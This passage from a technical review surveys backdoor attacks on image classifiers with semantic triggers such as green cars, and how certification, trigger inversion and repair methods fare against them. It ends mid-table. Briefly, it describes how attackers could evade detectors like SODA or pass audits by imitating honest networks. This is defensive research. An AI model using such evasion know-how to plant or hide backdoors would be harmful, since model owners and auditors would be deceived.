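Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, certify hue shifts without any noise. The formula that turns a hue back into red, green and blue values is made of straight-line pieces, so they can write it as an extra layer in front of the model. The enlarged network has a single input, the size of the shift, and existing verification software can bound its outputs over a whole interval of shifts. Testing a thousand separate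 hues would not prove robustness, because the prediction could still change between two of them.

The table gives the average shift, in degrees, that could be certified across 200 test images per network. The second column gives the result when the verifier is given only the range of values each pixel could take, and not the fact that all the pixels move together.

| Network | Pixel ranges only | With the hue layer | With the hue layer and many small intervals | Smallest shift found that changed the prediction |
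|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.7° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Traffic signs | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Traffic signs, trained on altered colours too | 5.5° | 47° | 144° | 148° |

A shift of up to 180° in either direction covers the whole wheel. None of the averages reaches that, though individual images may have. For three of the networks, the last two columns nearly agree, so the proofs were close to the best possible and the networks did change their answers at larger shifts. The test was fairly lenient because it considered only one randomly chosen wrong class for each image.

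Suppose a certificate covers the whole colour wheel for a photograph of a red car, and the model predicts "car". The model then also predicts "car" when the car in that photograph is recoloured green, even if an attacker relabelled every green car in the training data as a frog. If the backdoor worked on the green version, the certificate could not exist. An owner who tried to certify a photograph of a green car would then find that the prediction changed with the colour, which would be a useful warning.

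Smoothing offers a simpler way to cover every hue, although Li and colleagues did not test it. Hue shifts add up, so they are resolvable, and a shift of 360° restores the original hue. If the owner makes copies of a photograph with hue shifts drawn evenly from the full 360°, any hue-shifted version of that photograph produces the same mixture of copies. The vote therefore cannot depend on the starting hue, apart from rounding and chance differences in sampling. A backdoored model might answer "frog" whenever a car's hue falls within a 60° band of greens and "car" otherwise. One sixth of the copies fall in that band, so "car" wins by five to one, even when the original photograph shows a green car.

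This works only if the model recognises cars in odd colours, and it would probably need training on hue-shifted images to do so.

### What the hue certificate leaves out

Both methods shift the hue of the entire photograph, but repainting a car changes only the car. A 120° shift turns a red car under a blue sky into a green car under a red sky. The certificate covers that image, but not one of the same car repainted green under the same blue sky. An owner could restrict the shift to the car's pixels, but would then depend on software to find those pixels correctly.

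White, grey and black cars have no hue, so a hue shift doesn't change them. Painting a white car green changes its saturation, the strength of the colour. Mohapatra and colleagues also certify saturation, but separately from hue, and on average only for changes of 0.31 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A certificate over hue doesn't cover triggers such as racing stripes on a car, a striped wall behind it or sunglasses on a person. Certifying against several kinds of change at once helps only a little. Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet photographs against blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together, after narrowing the range of each. An attacker could still choose a trigger that none of the four covers.

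In some tasks, the label should depend on hue. A model that gives the same label at every hue cannot distinguish a red signal lamp from a green one that otherwise looks the same. The owner could instead certify a narrow range of hue shifts, such as 30° either way, but that range would exclude a trigger that turns something from red to green. Someone therefore has to judge which family of changes suits the task before any proof begins.

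### Changes learned from examples

Nobody has an exact formula for how snow, evening light or a pair of sunglasses changes an image. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) instead trains a neural network on pairs of images, where one is a changed version of the other. The network g(z, x) takes an image x and a list of numbers z, called a latent code, which sets the kind and strength of the change. The certificate covers all the images g(z, x) for which the norm of z is smaller than some radius. The codes allowed by this limit form a norm ball, so smoothing works as before, with the noise added to z.

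They trained one such generator on CIFAR-10 images and 12 altered versions of each, including fog, frost, motion blur and heavy compression. With the strongest noise they tried, they certified a correct answer for 39.4% of test images out to a latent radius of 3.9, which covers about half of the real altered images. At a radius of 10.2, which covers about three quarters of them, they could not certify any. The smoothed model was 86.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary model.

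The certificate covers only images the generator can produce. Wong and Kolter therefore require that the generator can closely approximate every real altered image, and they prove that successful training ensures this. The average approximation error on the CIFAR-10 images was 0.005. If that is the mean squared difference per pixel value, the measure they give as an example, each value in the nearest generated image typically differs from the real one by about 18 levels out of 255. The model could therefore, in principle, treat the real image differently from the generated one.

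The same method could address some semantic triggers. Wong and Kolter also learned changes of lighting, using about a thousand scenes that other researchers had photographed under 25 different lights. Poor light was one of the triggers in Sun and colleagues' experiments. For sunglasses, the owner would need pairs of photographs of people with and without them. The owner would have to suspect sunglasses before collecting these, and the learned set might not include frames unlike any in the photographs.

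*GSmooth* (2022) covers changes that have a formula but are too hard to handle with the TSS proofs, such as zoom blur. It uses a neural network to approximate the transformation, and the proof applies to that approximation.

### Changes drawn by a generative model

Generative models can alter a picture in ways that would be hard to collect as before-and-after pairs. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, used one that converts a photograph of a face into a latent code and codes back into faces. They drew a straight line between the codes of a photograph and its mirror image. The faces decoded along this line appear to turn gradually from one side to the other.

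Their method follows the line through the generator and then through the classifier. Each layer bends the line at certain points, so the method keeps a list of straight pieces and replaces groups of short ones with boxes that contain them. The boxes may include images that are not on the line, so the method may fail to find a proof, but any proof it does find is certain to be correct, unlike a guarantee from smoothing. Many older verification methods could not give this guarantee because any set they used had to include the average of the two end images, which is a double exposure rather than a face.

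The classifier predicted 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". For one photograph, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of the 40 predictions stayed the same throughout the turn of the head. When a moustache was added instead, 30 stayed the same. The prediction for "no beard" changed, but they proved that it stayed the same along 83.52% to 83.53% of the line. A later version of the work, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), lists hair colour and age among the changes that generative models can make.

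A proof may fail because of either the generator or the classifier. Mirman and colleagues say that one can check a classifier with a trusted generator or a generator with a trusted classifier, but that someone who trusts neither can check only whether they agree. A successful proof also depends on the generator, so if the generator draws sunglasses as faint shadows, the certificate covers only those shadows. Rare features are a particular worry because a generator trained on only 30 green cars will probably draw green cars badly, and attackers have good reason to choose rare features as triggers.

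The generator must also be smooth. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) requires that a small step in the latent code change the image slightly but noticeably, and shows that an off-the-shelf generator can badly distort the image after such a step.

### Neighbouring images and text prompts

Two methods from 2026 do not need a separate generator. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) find the 500 images in a dataset that are most similar to the test image and measure how these neighbours vary. The method then adds more noise in the directions where the neighbours differ a lot and little or none elsewhere. The certified region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that reaches furthest in the directions of greatest variation.

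On photographs of faces that a model sorts into smiling and not smiling, this method gave 92% certified accuracy at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. However, the two figures cover different regions. Ordinary smoothing applies the setting to every pixel, while this method multiplies the neighbours' own variation by it, and the ellipsoid has no width outside the directions in which the neighbours vary.

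The ellipsoid is also small compared with the distance to any real image. Distance here is measured in standard deviations of the neighbours' variation along each direction. With the 100 noisy copies that Niazi and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote at their highest setting gives a radius of about 1.5. A typical neighbour differs by about one standard deviation in each of 499 directions, so it lies about √499 ≈ 22 units from the centre. If the test image showed a red car and its neighbours included green ones, the certificate would reach only about a fifteenth of the way to them.

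Niazi and colleagues also keep the shape of the noise fixed while the image changes. A system given the changed image would look up that image's own neighbours and use different noise, and the guarantee does not cover the vote taken with that noise.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) defines a change of meaning with two prompts written by the user, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The method works on models that turn images and text into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when an image matches a text. It moves the image's embedding in the direction the prompts define and calculates exactly where the predicted class changes. In one example, a picture of gyoza kept its label for about three quarters of the way towards "triangular", and then the label changed to "samosa".

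This is quick and works for anything a user can name, including a green car. But it would be a poor check for backdoors, because it certifies the embedding that the prompts suggest and never runs a picture of a green car through the image encoder. If an attacker had trained the encoder to give green cars the embedding of a frog, the path from "car" to "green car" could still look safe.

### Extending the idea to poisoned training data

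All these certificates take the trained model as given. Weber and colleagues suggested extending RAB to semantic transformations. For hue, for example, the owner would shift the hue of every training image by a random angle, train a model on the result, repeat this many times and combine the models' predictions by vote. The certificate would then add up hue shifts instead of pixel differences.

Suppose an attacker recolours 30 red cars green and labels them as frogs. Each car's hue shifts by 120°, so the combined size of the change is √30 × 120°, or about 657°. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, a certificate covering this change would need noise with a standard deviation of about 513°. That is more than a full turn of the colour wheel, so every hue would be almost equally likely. The owner might as well draw the angles uniformly from the whole circle. The random training sets would then have the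 same distribution whatever hue shifts the attacker had made, so the shifts could not affect the vote.

Such a certificate would have some value even when the attacker relabels photographs of cars that were already green, where RAB itself guarantees nothing. The outcome would be the same as if the attacker had shifted the photographs to other hues before relabelling them. The 30 false labels would remain, but on cars of every colour, alongside nearly 5,000 correctly labelled ones, so the models would be unlikely to associate green with frogs. But the models would also be unable to use hue for anything else, and they would still learn to associate stripes with frogs from 30 relabelled cars in front of striped walls.

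## Why do general-purpose backdoor defences often miss semantic triggers?

Practical defences don't offer guarantees, so they don't need a norm ball or a limit on the number of poisoned examples. But many still rely on the trigger being small, looking the same in every image or standing apart from the rest of the picture, which is close to the assumption behind norm-bounded certificates. A yellow square on a stop sign has all three properties, while a semantic trigger such as the colour of a car has none.

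Researchers have mostly tested defences on triggers that fit the defences' assumptions. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. For over 73% of the defences, the tests included MNIST or CIFAR-10, and few tests involved an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

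Trigger inversion means searching a trained model for an input change that sends many inputs to one class. The defender needs the model and some clean images, but not the training data. The best-known method dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treated a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. It normally takes a large change to make a model classify all kinds of road sign as speed limits, but in a backdoored model a sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse looks for such shortcuts in four steps:

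1. Pick one class as the suspected target and collect clean images from the others.
2. Search for a pattern Δ and a mask m, a grid of numbers from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.
3. Adjust both to minimise the classification loss for the suspected target plus λ|m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The weight λ varies during the search, so that the mask shrinks but the pattern still sends over 99% of the images to the target.
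4. Repeat this for every class, and flag any class whose mask is unusually small.

To decide which masks are unusually small, the method calculates the median mask size and the median distance of mask sizes from that median. Suppose the median size is 100 pixels and the median distance is 10. The method multiplies the distance by a standard factor of 1.4826 to get 14.8. A mask of 16 pixels is 84 below the median, so its anomaly index is 84/14.8, or 5.7. The method flags any mask smaller than the median with an index above 2. A mask of 80 pixels has an index of 1.4, so the method does not flag it.

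This worked well on patches and watermarks. All six backdoored models in the main experiments had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. But when Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on German traffic signs, detection failed once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, about a fifth of the picture.

A green-car trigger breaks two of the method's assumptions. Green paint follows the outline of each car, so no small, fixed group of pixels turns every car green. The trigger also works on only one class, but the basic search requires a change that works on all of them. For backdoors with one victim class, Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of classes separately, and this worked for a patch trigger on handwritten digits. They did not design the method to detect triggers like green cars. They define a trigger as something added to an input, and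 count simple mislabelling as a different kind of attack.

Searching every pair of classes is slow. A model with N classes has N possible targets for a trigger that works on every class, and N(N − 1) pairs of victim and target, so a full scan takes N² searches, or a million for ImageNet. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces K-Arm, which chooses the option to search next much as a gambler chooses among slot machines. K-Arm first discards unlikely options and gives each of the rest two short rounds of searching. It then spends most further rounds on the option whose trigger is smallest or shrinking fastest, but picks at random 30% of the time in case another option's trigger is just slow to shrink at first. It flags the model if the smallest trigger ends up below a fixed size.

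K-Arm also checks whether two classes are naturally similar. If they are, a small change can turn either into the other, whereas a planted backdoor usually works in one direction, so K-Arm tests both directions. Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In three rounds of models with polygon-shaped patches, the two-way check raised accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%.

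K-Arm can search for triggers that affect a single victim class, such as one that turns only cars into frogs. But the trigger must still be a small, fixed pattern, and Shen and colleagues place composite triggers and image filters outside the method's scope.

### Testing the inputs

Other defences examine each image as it arrives. STRIP makes many altered copies of the image, typically by blending it with other pictures, and measures how much the predictions vary. An ordinary stop sign soon becomes unrecognisable, but the model keeps classifying one with a working sticker as "speed limit". SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, since predictions for images with a trigger tend to change less.

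Both tests work only if the trigger survives after the object it appears on becomes unrecognisable. A pure yellow square has red, green and blue values of (1, 1, 0), and it stays yellow when these are scaled up because 1 is the maximum. A green car with values of (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) turns white when they are multiplied by five. Blending has a similar effect, since whatever hides the car also hides its colour. The predictions for a green car should therefore vary about as much as those for any other car, though neither Sun and colleagues nor Berta and colleagues ran STRIP to check.

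### Larger searches find natural features

If trigger inversion searches for larger changes, it can also find changes that fool clean models. If someone covers 80% of a photograph with a picture of a frog, any good classifier will probably label it "frog". Even small natural features can fool a clean model. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a 25 × 25 pixel patch, resembling a junco's eyes and beak, that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

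Searching for larger triggers can cause many false alarms. In one TrojAI round, the polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. ABS, an existing trigger-inversion method, needed a size limit of 3,200 pixels to be able to find them all, and with that limit it raised false alarms on over 400 of 552 clean models.

EX-RAY checks the triggers that such a search finds. It first finds the smallest group of neurons whose values, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the predictions. It then finds the group that separates victim images with the trigger from the same images without it. If the two groups overlap heavily, the trigger consists of features that already distinguish the classes, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural. Otherwise it reports a backdoor.

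EX-RAY made larger searches usable for some semantic triggers. With a limit of 600 pixels, ABS caught all five models with the composite backdoor that makes a model label a car plus an airplane as a bird, but it also flagged all 20 clean models. EX-RAY kept the five correct detections and cut the false alarms to four. For triggers that look like reflections in a window, it kept all five detections and cut false alarms from 17 to three.

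EX-RAY can fail when the trigger resembles a feature that already distinguishes the victim and target classes. In one TrojAI model, the trigger was a red polygon, and one of these classes had red borders while the other had white ones. EX-RAY wrongly classified the trigger as a natural feature. Green cars labelled as frogs might cause the same error, since many frogs are green.

### Detection results on semantic triggers

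Sun and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and EX-RAY on their 14 backdoored networks and seven clean ones. This table summarises the results using Youden's J, the measure that Berta and colleagues use. J is the share of backdoored models that a detector flags, plus the share of clean models that it passes, minus 1. Perfect detection scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average. The J values are calculated from Sun and colleagues' counts, with a 50% cutoff for EX-RAY's reported probabilities.

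| Method | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1 of 14 | 3 of 7 | −0.36 |
| K-Arm | 7 of 14 | 3 of 7 | 0.07 |
| EX-RAY | 9 of 14 | 0 of 7 | 0.64 |

Neural Cleanse did worse than guessing. It flagged only one backdoored network, which was trained to classify cars in front of a striped wall as trucks, but it identified "cat" as the target class. It also identified "cat" as the target in both clean CIFAR-10 networks, so it had probably found a natural feature of cats. The results list no victim classes, which suggests that Sun and colleagues ran the basic search rather than the slower search over pairs of classes.

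K-Arm did search pairs of classes, but it never identified the right one. Judging by the class numbers in the results, it mostly found classes that look alike. In both backdoored sign-language networks, it picked the letters M and N, which have very similar hand shapes. In a clean traffic-sign network, it picked the 50 and 60 km/h limits, and in all three Caltech101 networks, including the clean one, it picked the dataset's two classes of faces. The two-way check should have ruled out such pairs.

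EX-RAY partly succeeded. It gave the two green-car networks backdoor probabilities of 98% and 94%, despite the resemblance between green cars and frogs, and it gave every clean network less than 50%. But it missed both sign-language backdoors, both Caltech101 backdoors and the digit 2 on black. Sun and colleagues report only its probabilities, so it is unclear whether it recovered anything resembling green paint or flagged the green-car networks for another reason.

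Berta and colleagues tested detectors on their own backdoors, such as flowers labelled as ships. For each dataset they trained one group of ordinary networks and two groups hardened against adversarial examples, with 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks in each group.

| Method | J on CIFAR-10 | J on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | −0.07 to 0.36 | 0 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.14 to 0.50 |
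| EX-RAY | Not reported | 0 to 0.21 |
| DFTND | 0 | Not reported |

DFTND compares the change that makes a model misclassify one image with a single change that makes it misclassify many. If a backdoor provides a shortcut, the two changes should be similar. DFTND classified every CIFAR-10 network as clean, with a highest score of 14.22, far below the alarm threshold of 100. This makes sense because the backdoor gives ordinary images no shortcut. Adding something to a photograph of a car does not turn it into a flower, so a search that starts from ordinary images such as cars is unlikely to reach one. This may also explain why EX-RAY did so much worse here than on Sun and colleagues' networks.

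Even the better scores in the table are weak evidence that these defences work. K-Arm's 0.36 means it classified 19 of 28 networks correctly. Guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and K-Arm scored zero or below in the other five groups, so the result may be luck. SCALE-UP scores images rather than models, so Berta and colleagues combined its scores over many images. They then chose the cut-off and the way of combining scores that gave the best J for each group, which inflates its results.

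### Repairing a network without finding the trigger

An owner could skip detection and try to remove any backdoor that might be there. Sun and colleagues tried four repair methods besides smoothing:

- **ANP** switches off the neurons whose disturbance affects the predictions most.
- **NAD** fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal responses.
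- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, to weaken the network's reliance on coincidental features.
- **MOTH** trains the network so that it takes a larger change to turn one class into another.

The attacks had an average success rate of 97% before repair. The averages below cover all 14 backdoored networks.

| Method | Triggers with a success rate below 15% after repair | Average success rate after repair | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
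|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | "Turn left" signs, striped T-shirts, digit 2 on black, brains, kangaroos | 34% | 2.6 |
| ANP | Green cars (smaller network), "turn left" signs, "keep left" signs, digit 8 on blue, letter Z | 52% | 1.9 |
| DFR | "Turn left" signs, striped T-shirts, digit 8 on blue, digit 2 on black | 68% | 2.3 |
| MOTH | "Keep left" signs | 92% | 11.1 |

NAD, ANP and DFR each disabled some backdoors almost completely, often with little loss of accuracy. NAD, for example, cut the attack success rate for "turn left" signs from 97% to 7% and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. ANP had no effect on five networks, but it reduced the success rate of the attack on the digit 2 to 21%, which Sun and colleagues count as a successful defence.

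Some repairs greatly reduced the network's accuracy. NAD lowered it by about 17 points on the network with the brain trigger and 10 on the one with the kangaroo trigger. The defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. For Caltech101, that is at most about 450 images across 101 classes, perhaps too few to retrain on. ANP lowered accuracy by 19 points on the network with the letter Z, and MOTH lowered it by 26 points in the only case where it succeeded.

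In five networks, no repair method brought the backdoor's success rate below 15%: the larger green-car network, both striped-wall networks, the plaid-shirt network and the network with the letter A in good light. The letter A backdoor still worked at least 93% of the time after every repair. For rare triggers, a lack of examples may be part of the problem, since a random 5% of CIFAR-10's training images would include only one or two green cars.

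An owner who did not know the trigger would also struggle to choose among these methods. The success rates in the table come from images that contain the trigger, which the owner would not have known to collect. After any repair, the owner could measure the loss of accuracy but could not tell whether the backdoor was gone.

### Searching among features instead of pixels

Small-mask searches also miss triggers that alter the whole image, such as an Instagram filter. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, therefore look for the trigger's effect inside the network. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network near its end, where it has already turned the image into features. It then trains a second network to redraw clean images, under three conditions:

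1. The redrawn images must resemble the originals.
2. They must all have nearly the same values on a small group of features, at most 5% of the total in the standard setting.
3. Giving those values to other images must send them to the target class.

The change can now cover every pixel and differ from one image to the next, as long as its effect on the chosen features stays the same. In a test with 20 clean networks and 20 backdoored with filters, FeatureRE detected 18 of the backdoored networks and raised one false alarm, for a J of 0.85, while K-Arm detected none. Across the main experiments, FeatureRE classified 93% of the networks correctly.

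Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, instead search for a different way of encoding the image, in which the trigger is small. If φ converts an image into the new encoding and φ⁻¹ converts it back, the altered image is

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t),

where m is again a mask and t is the pattern. Neural Cleanse is the special case in which φ leaves the image as it is. UNICORN trains two neural networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹, and limits the mask to 10% of the encoded values.

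In principle this could describe a green car. Recolouring 300 pixels of a red car changes up to 900 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If the encoding stored hue separately, the recolouring would change only 300 values, just under 10%. But the mask is the same for every image, so the encoding would still have to work for cars of different shapes in different places.

UNICORN's recovered triggers had an average success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks. When the original trigger was a slight warping of the image, UNICORN's recovered triggers worked almost 100% of the time in one type of network, compared with 62% for Neural Cleanse's. These figures measure how well the recovered triggers work, not how many backdoored networks a defender would correctly identify.

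Both methods' main experiments used changes that a program can apply to any image, such as patches, blended patterns, filters and warping. None used an unaltered natural trigger. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Berta and colleagues tested either method, so it is unknown how well feature-space inversion works on green cars.

One of UNICORN's conditions would probably hinder its search for semantic triggers. The trigger's features must produce the target class whatever else the image shows, and UNICORN checks this by combining them with features from randomly chosen images. If the check combined "green" with the features of a ship, Sun and colleagues' green-car networks would classify the result as a ship, and the search would reject the correct trigger. A defender could avoid this by using only images of cars. FeatureRE already searches one pair of classes at a time, so it may have less difficulty.

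*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes UNICORN as a robust solution, citing its results on the same eight attacks. It also suggests that trigger inversion works because a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around images that contain the trigger, which makes those images easier for a step-by-step search to find. Semantic triggers may share this property, since many kept working when Sun and colleagues added random noise. If they do, a search that could represent "the same car in green" might find the backdoor fairly easily.

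## How well do defences designed for semantic triggers work?

In their designers' own tests, defences designed for semantic triggers do much better than general-purpose defences, but none has yet proved reliable across different kinds of semantic backdoor. SODA, the most closely examined of them, classified all 21 of its designers' networks correctly but did little better than chance on many of the networks that another group trained. Some of these defences work on a finished model with a few clean images, while others need the whole training set or control over training.

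### How SODA finds a backdoor

Sun and colleagues designed SODA for someone who has received a trained network, can read its weights and has some clean, labelled images. In their experiments, the clean images amounted to 5% of the training set and did not have to contain the trigger. SODA examines how neurons near the network's output affect each class, because a network that classifies green cars as frogs must somewhere connect features of cars to "frog". It does not search for a change to the input.

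Detection takes four steps:

1. Take a neuron in the last dense layer before the output, add 1 to its value, and record how much each class score changes, ignoring the sign. Average the change over the clean images, and repeat this for every neuron. Each class now has a list of effects, one per neuron.
2. For each class, compute the correlation between its list and the average list of the other classes. A correlation of 1 means that the same neurons matter to the same relative degree.
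3. If one class has an unusually low correlation, name it as the target class. If none does, report that the network is clean.
4. Show the network clean images from the other classes, and measure how high each class scores for the target. Name the class with an unusually high score as the victim class.

Adding 1 is important because the neurons behind a backdoor may be inactive on every clean image, in which case switching them off changes nothing. Sun and colleagues also tried ranking neurons by the effect of removing them, but that version identified only three of the 14 backdoors and raised a false alarm on one clean network.

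In most image classifiers, the class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's neurons, so adding 1 to a neuron changes each score by the weight connecting the neuron to that score. For these networks, the first three steps amount to comparing the sizes of those weights, and the clean images affect only the later steps.

Sun and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The correlation is 0.45 for the digit 3, 0.60 for 8, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the other digits, with a median of 0.68 across all ten. SODA uses the same anomaly index as Neural Cleanse, with a cut-off of 2. The index is 4.4 for the digit 3 and 1.5 for the digit 8, so SODA correctly identifies 3 as the target class.

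To find the victim class, SODA compares the average scores for "3" on clean images of each other digit. Images of 8 have the highest score, 1.67, followed by images of 5 with 1.08, and images of 4 have the lowest, −2.55. The high score for 8 makes sense because an 8 is shaped like a 3 and the backdoor relies partly on that shape. But the evidence is weaker at this step, since the index for 8 is only about 1.6 by the rule used for the target class. Sun and colleagues presumably applied a looser cut-off.

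### How SODA removes a backdoor

Once SODA has identified a target class and a victim class, it takes clean images of the victim class and alters their pixels step by step to raise the target class's score. This is a form of trigger inversion, but it starts from the right pair of classes and does not require the change to be a small patch. This produces up to 100 images that should contain something like the trigger, and SODA labels them as the victim class.

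SODA then retrains the network on these images and the clean ones for up to five passes. It adjusts only the weights connected to neurons with unusually large effects on the target class, and leaves the others alone to preserve normal behaviour. The quantity it minimises is

L = L₁ − αL₂,

where L₁ is the classification loss on all the images with their correct labels, and L₂ is the loss on the altered images if "target class" were the correct answer. Subtracting L₂ pushes the altered images away from the target class, and α sets how hard.

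In the digit network, the repair cut the attack success rate from 98% to 0 and lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 97.5%.

### SODA's results in its designers' tests

SODA correctly identified all seven clean networks and found the right target and victim class in all 14 backdoored ones. Detection took at most three minutes per network. The repair then cut the attack success rate, which had averaged 97%, to 0 in every backdoored network, including the five where no general-purpose repair had brought it below 15%. Accuracy fell by two percentage points on average. The larger green-car network lost the most, 4.9 points, while the network with the digit 2 on black gained 2.2.

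These results are impressive, but the sample is small. With no false alarms in seven clean networks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level. SODA also raised no false alarms on four more clean digit networks, even when one digit had only 1% as many training images as the others.

SODA's success also depends on which layer it analyses. In the two smaller backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, it worked when it analysed the last layer or another deep one. In the middle layers it found the green-car backdoor but missed the striped-wall one, and in the early layers it missed both after running for almost ten hours on each.

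Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about SODA and trains the network to behave more uniformly in its last layer. SODA missed the backdoor in two of nine such networks, but those two were useless as classifiers, with accuracies of 11% and 21%. A better-designed attack might evade SODA while keeping the network accurate.

### Comparing a model with honest copies

Berta and colleagues consider a different situation, in which a consumer protection authority poses as a customer of a company that trains models to order. The authority supplies the training data, knows the type of network and all the training settings, and wants to find out whether the company has added a backdoor.

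The authority can't simply train its own copy and look for differences. Two honest runs of the same recipe produce different networks, because they start from different random weights and computers introduce small numerical differences. The authority therefore has to learn how much honest networks differ from one another:

1. Train 14 clean networks with the recipe, and 14 networks with backdoors of the authority's own choosing.
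2. Show the same set of images to the company's network and a clean reference network. For each image, compare the two lists of class scores using the cosine distance, which is 0 if the lists are proportional and grows as their directions diverge.
3. Take the standard deviation of these distances over all the images. This single number is the distance between the two networks.
4. Find the company's median distance from the clean reference networks. If it exceeds the cut-off that best separates the authority's own clean and backdoored networks, conclude that the company's network contains a backdoor.

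Suppose the classes are "car", "ship" and "frog". On a photograph of a car, the company's network gives scores of (6, 2, 1) and a clean network gives (5, 2, 1), so the cosine distance between them is 0.002. On an image that looks vaguely like a flower, the scores are (1, 6, 1) and (3, 2, 2), and the distance is 0.33. A backdoor that affects some images much more than others should raise the standard deviation of these distances.

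The authority doesn't need to guess the trigger. In the tests, the backdoor in the examined network used a randomly chosen kind of image, such as flowers, and the backdoors in the reference networks used kinds chosen separately at random.

The authority can show the networks ordinary test images, training images, random noise or two kinds of specially made image. Adversarial images are test images altered to increase the error of the network being examined. Inverted images are made by searching for images that the network confidently assigns to a class but represents internally in a different way from real members of that class. When a network had learned to classify fruit and vegetables as horses, some of its inverted images for "horse" looked like fruit.

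Berta and colleagues treated each of the 28 reference networks in turn as the company's network. The table gives Youden's J, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 on average for guessing. A hardened network is one trained on images altered within an L-infinity ball of radius 4 or 8 levels out of 255.

| Images shown | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, hardened (4) | CIFAR-10, hardened (8) | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, hardened (4) | Imagenette, hardened (8) |
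|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

A J of 0.86 means that the method classified 26 of 28 networks correctly. With so few networks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true J of 0.80. Hardening usually helped when the authority used test or adversarial images, so Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority request hardened networks. Hardening may make clean networks more alike and make a backdoor easier to detect.

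The scores on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette may be slightly inflated, because Berta and colleagues chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after comparing many options on these two datasets. Results were similar on three other network types. With CIFAR-10 test images, J was 1.00 for two of them and 0.86 for the third.

Other datasets were harder. With test images, J was 0.43 for a dataset of dog breeds and 0.50 for one of 100 people's faces. The best type of image differed between the two, with adversarial images reaching 0.79 on the dogs and training images reaching 0.71 on the faces. Inverted images scored 0.07 on the faces, about the same as guessing. The authority can choose the dataset, so it can avoid tasks where the method does badly.

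### A company that knows about the test

A dishonest company could train its backdoored network to imitate an honest one on ordinary images. Berta and colleagues tried this and found that it made test images much less useful. Inverted images held up best, probably because finding them involves searching for behaviour that ordinary images do not reveal. The networks that imitated honest ones most closely also tended to have weaker backdoors.

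In a mixed test on Imagenette, with ordinary and disguised backdoors, inverted images gave a J of 0.72 with 180 reference networks and 0.68 with 28. Test images gave 0.48 and 0.39, respectively. A J of 0.72 here means 43 correct answers out of 50 networks, which is useful but far from the perfect scores above.

A company that suspects a test could also train that one network honestly. The method examines only the network the authority ordered, so it gives no direct evidence about those the company sells to other customers. It also cannot test a service based on the company's private data, because the authority couldn't train comparable networks. A company that cuts costs by training for less time than agreed might fail the test without having planted a backdoor, though its customers might also want to know about the shortened training.

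Berta and colleagues estimate that the procedure takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one network. The authority can reuse the reference networks for as long as the task stays secret.

### Why did SODA fail on other networks?

Berta and colleagues also ran SODA on their CIFAR-10 networks. J was 0.07 on standard networks, 0.14 on mildly hardened ones and 0.64 on strongly hardened ones. These scores correspond to 15, 16 and 23 correct answers out of 28, and the first two are no better than expected from guessing. In tests by SODA's designers, J was 1.00.

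The comparison was fair to SODA. Berta and colleagues tried the settings recommended for the same dataset and network type, and reported results for whichever worked best. They also counted any alarm on a backdoored network as a success, even if SODA named the wrong target class.

| | SODA's original CIFAR-10 tests | Later CIFAR-10 tests |
|---|---|---|
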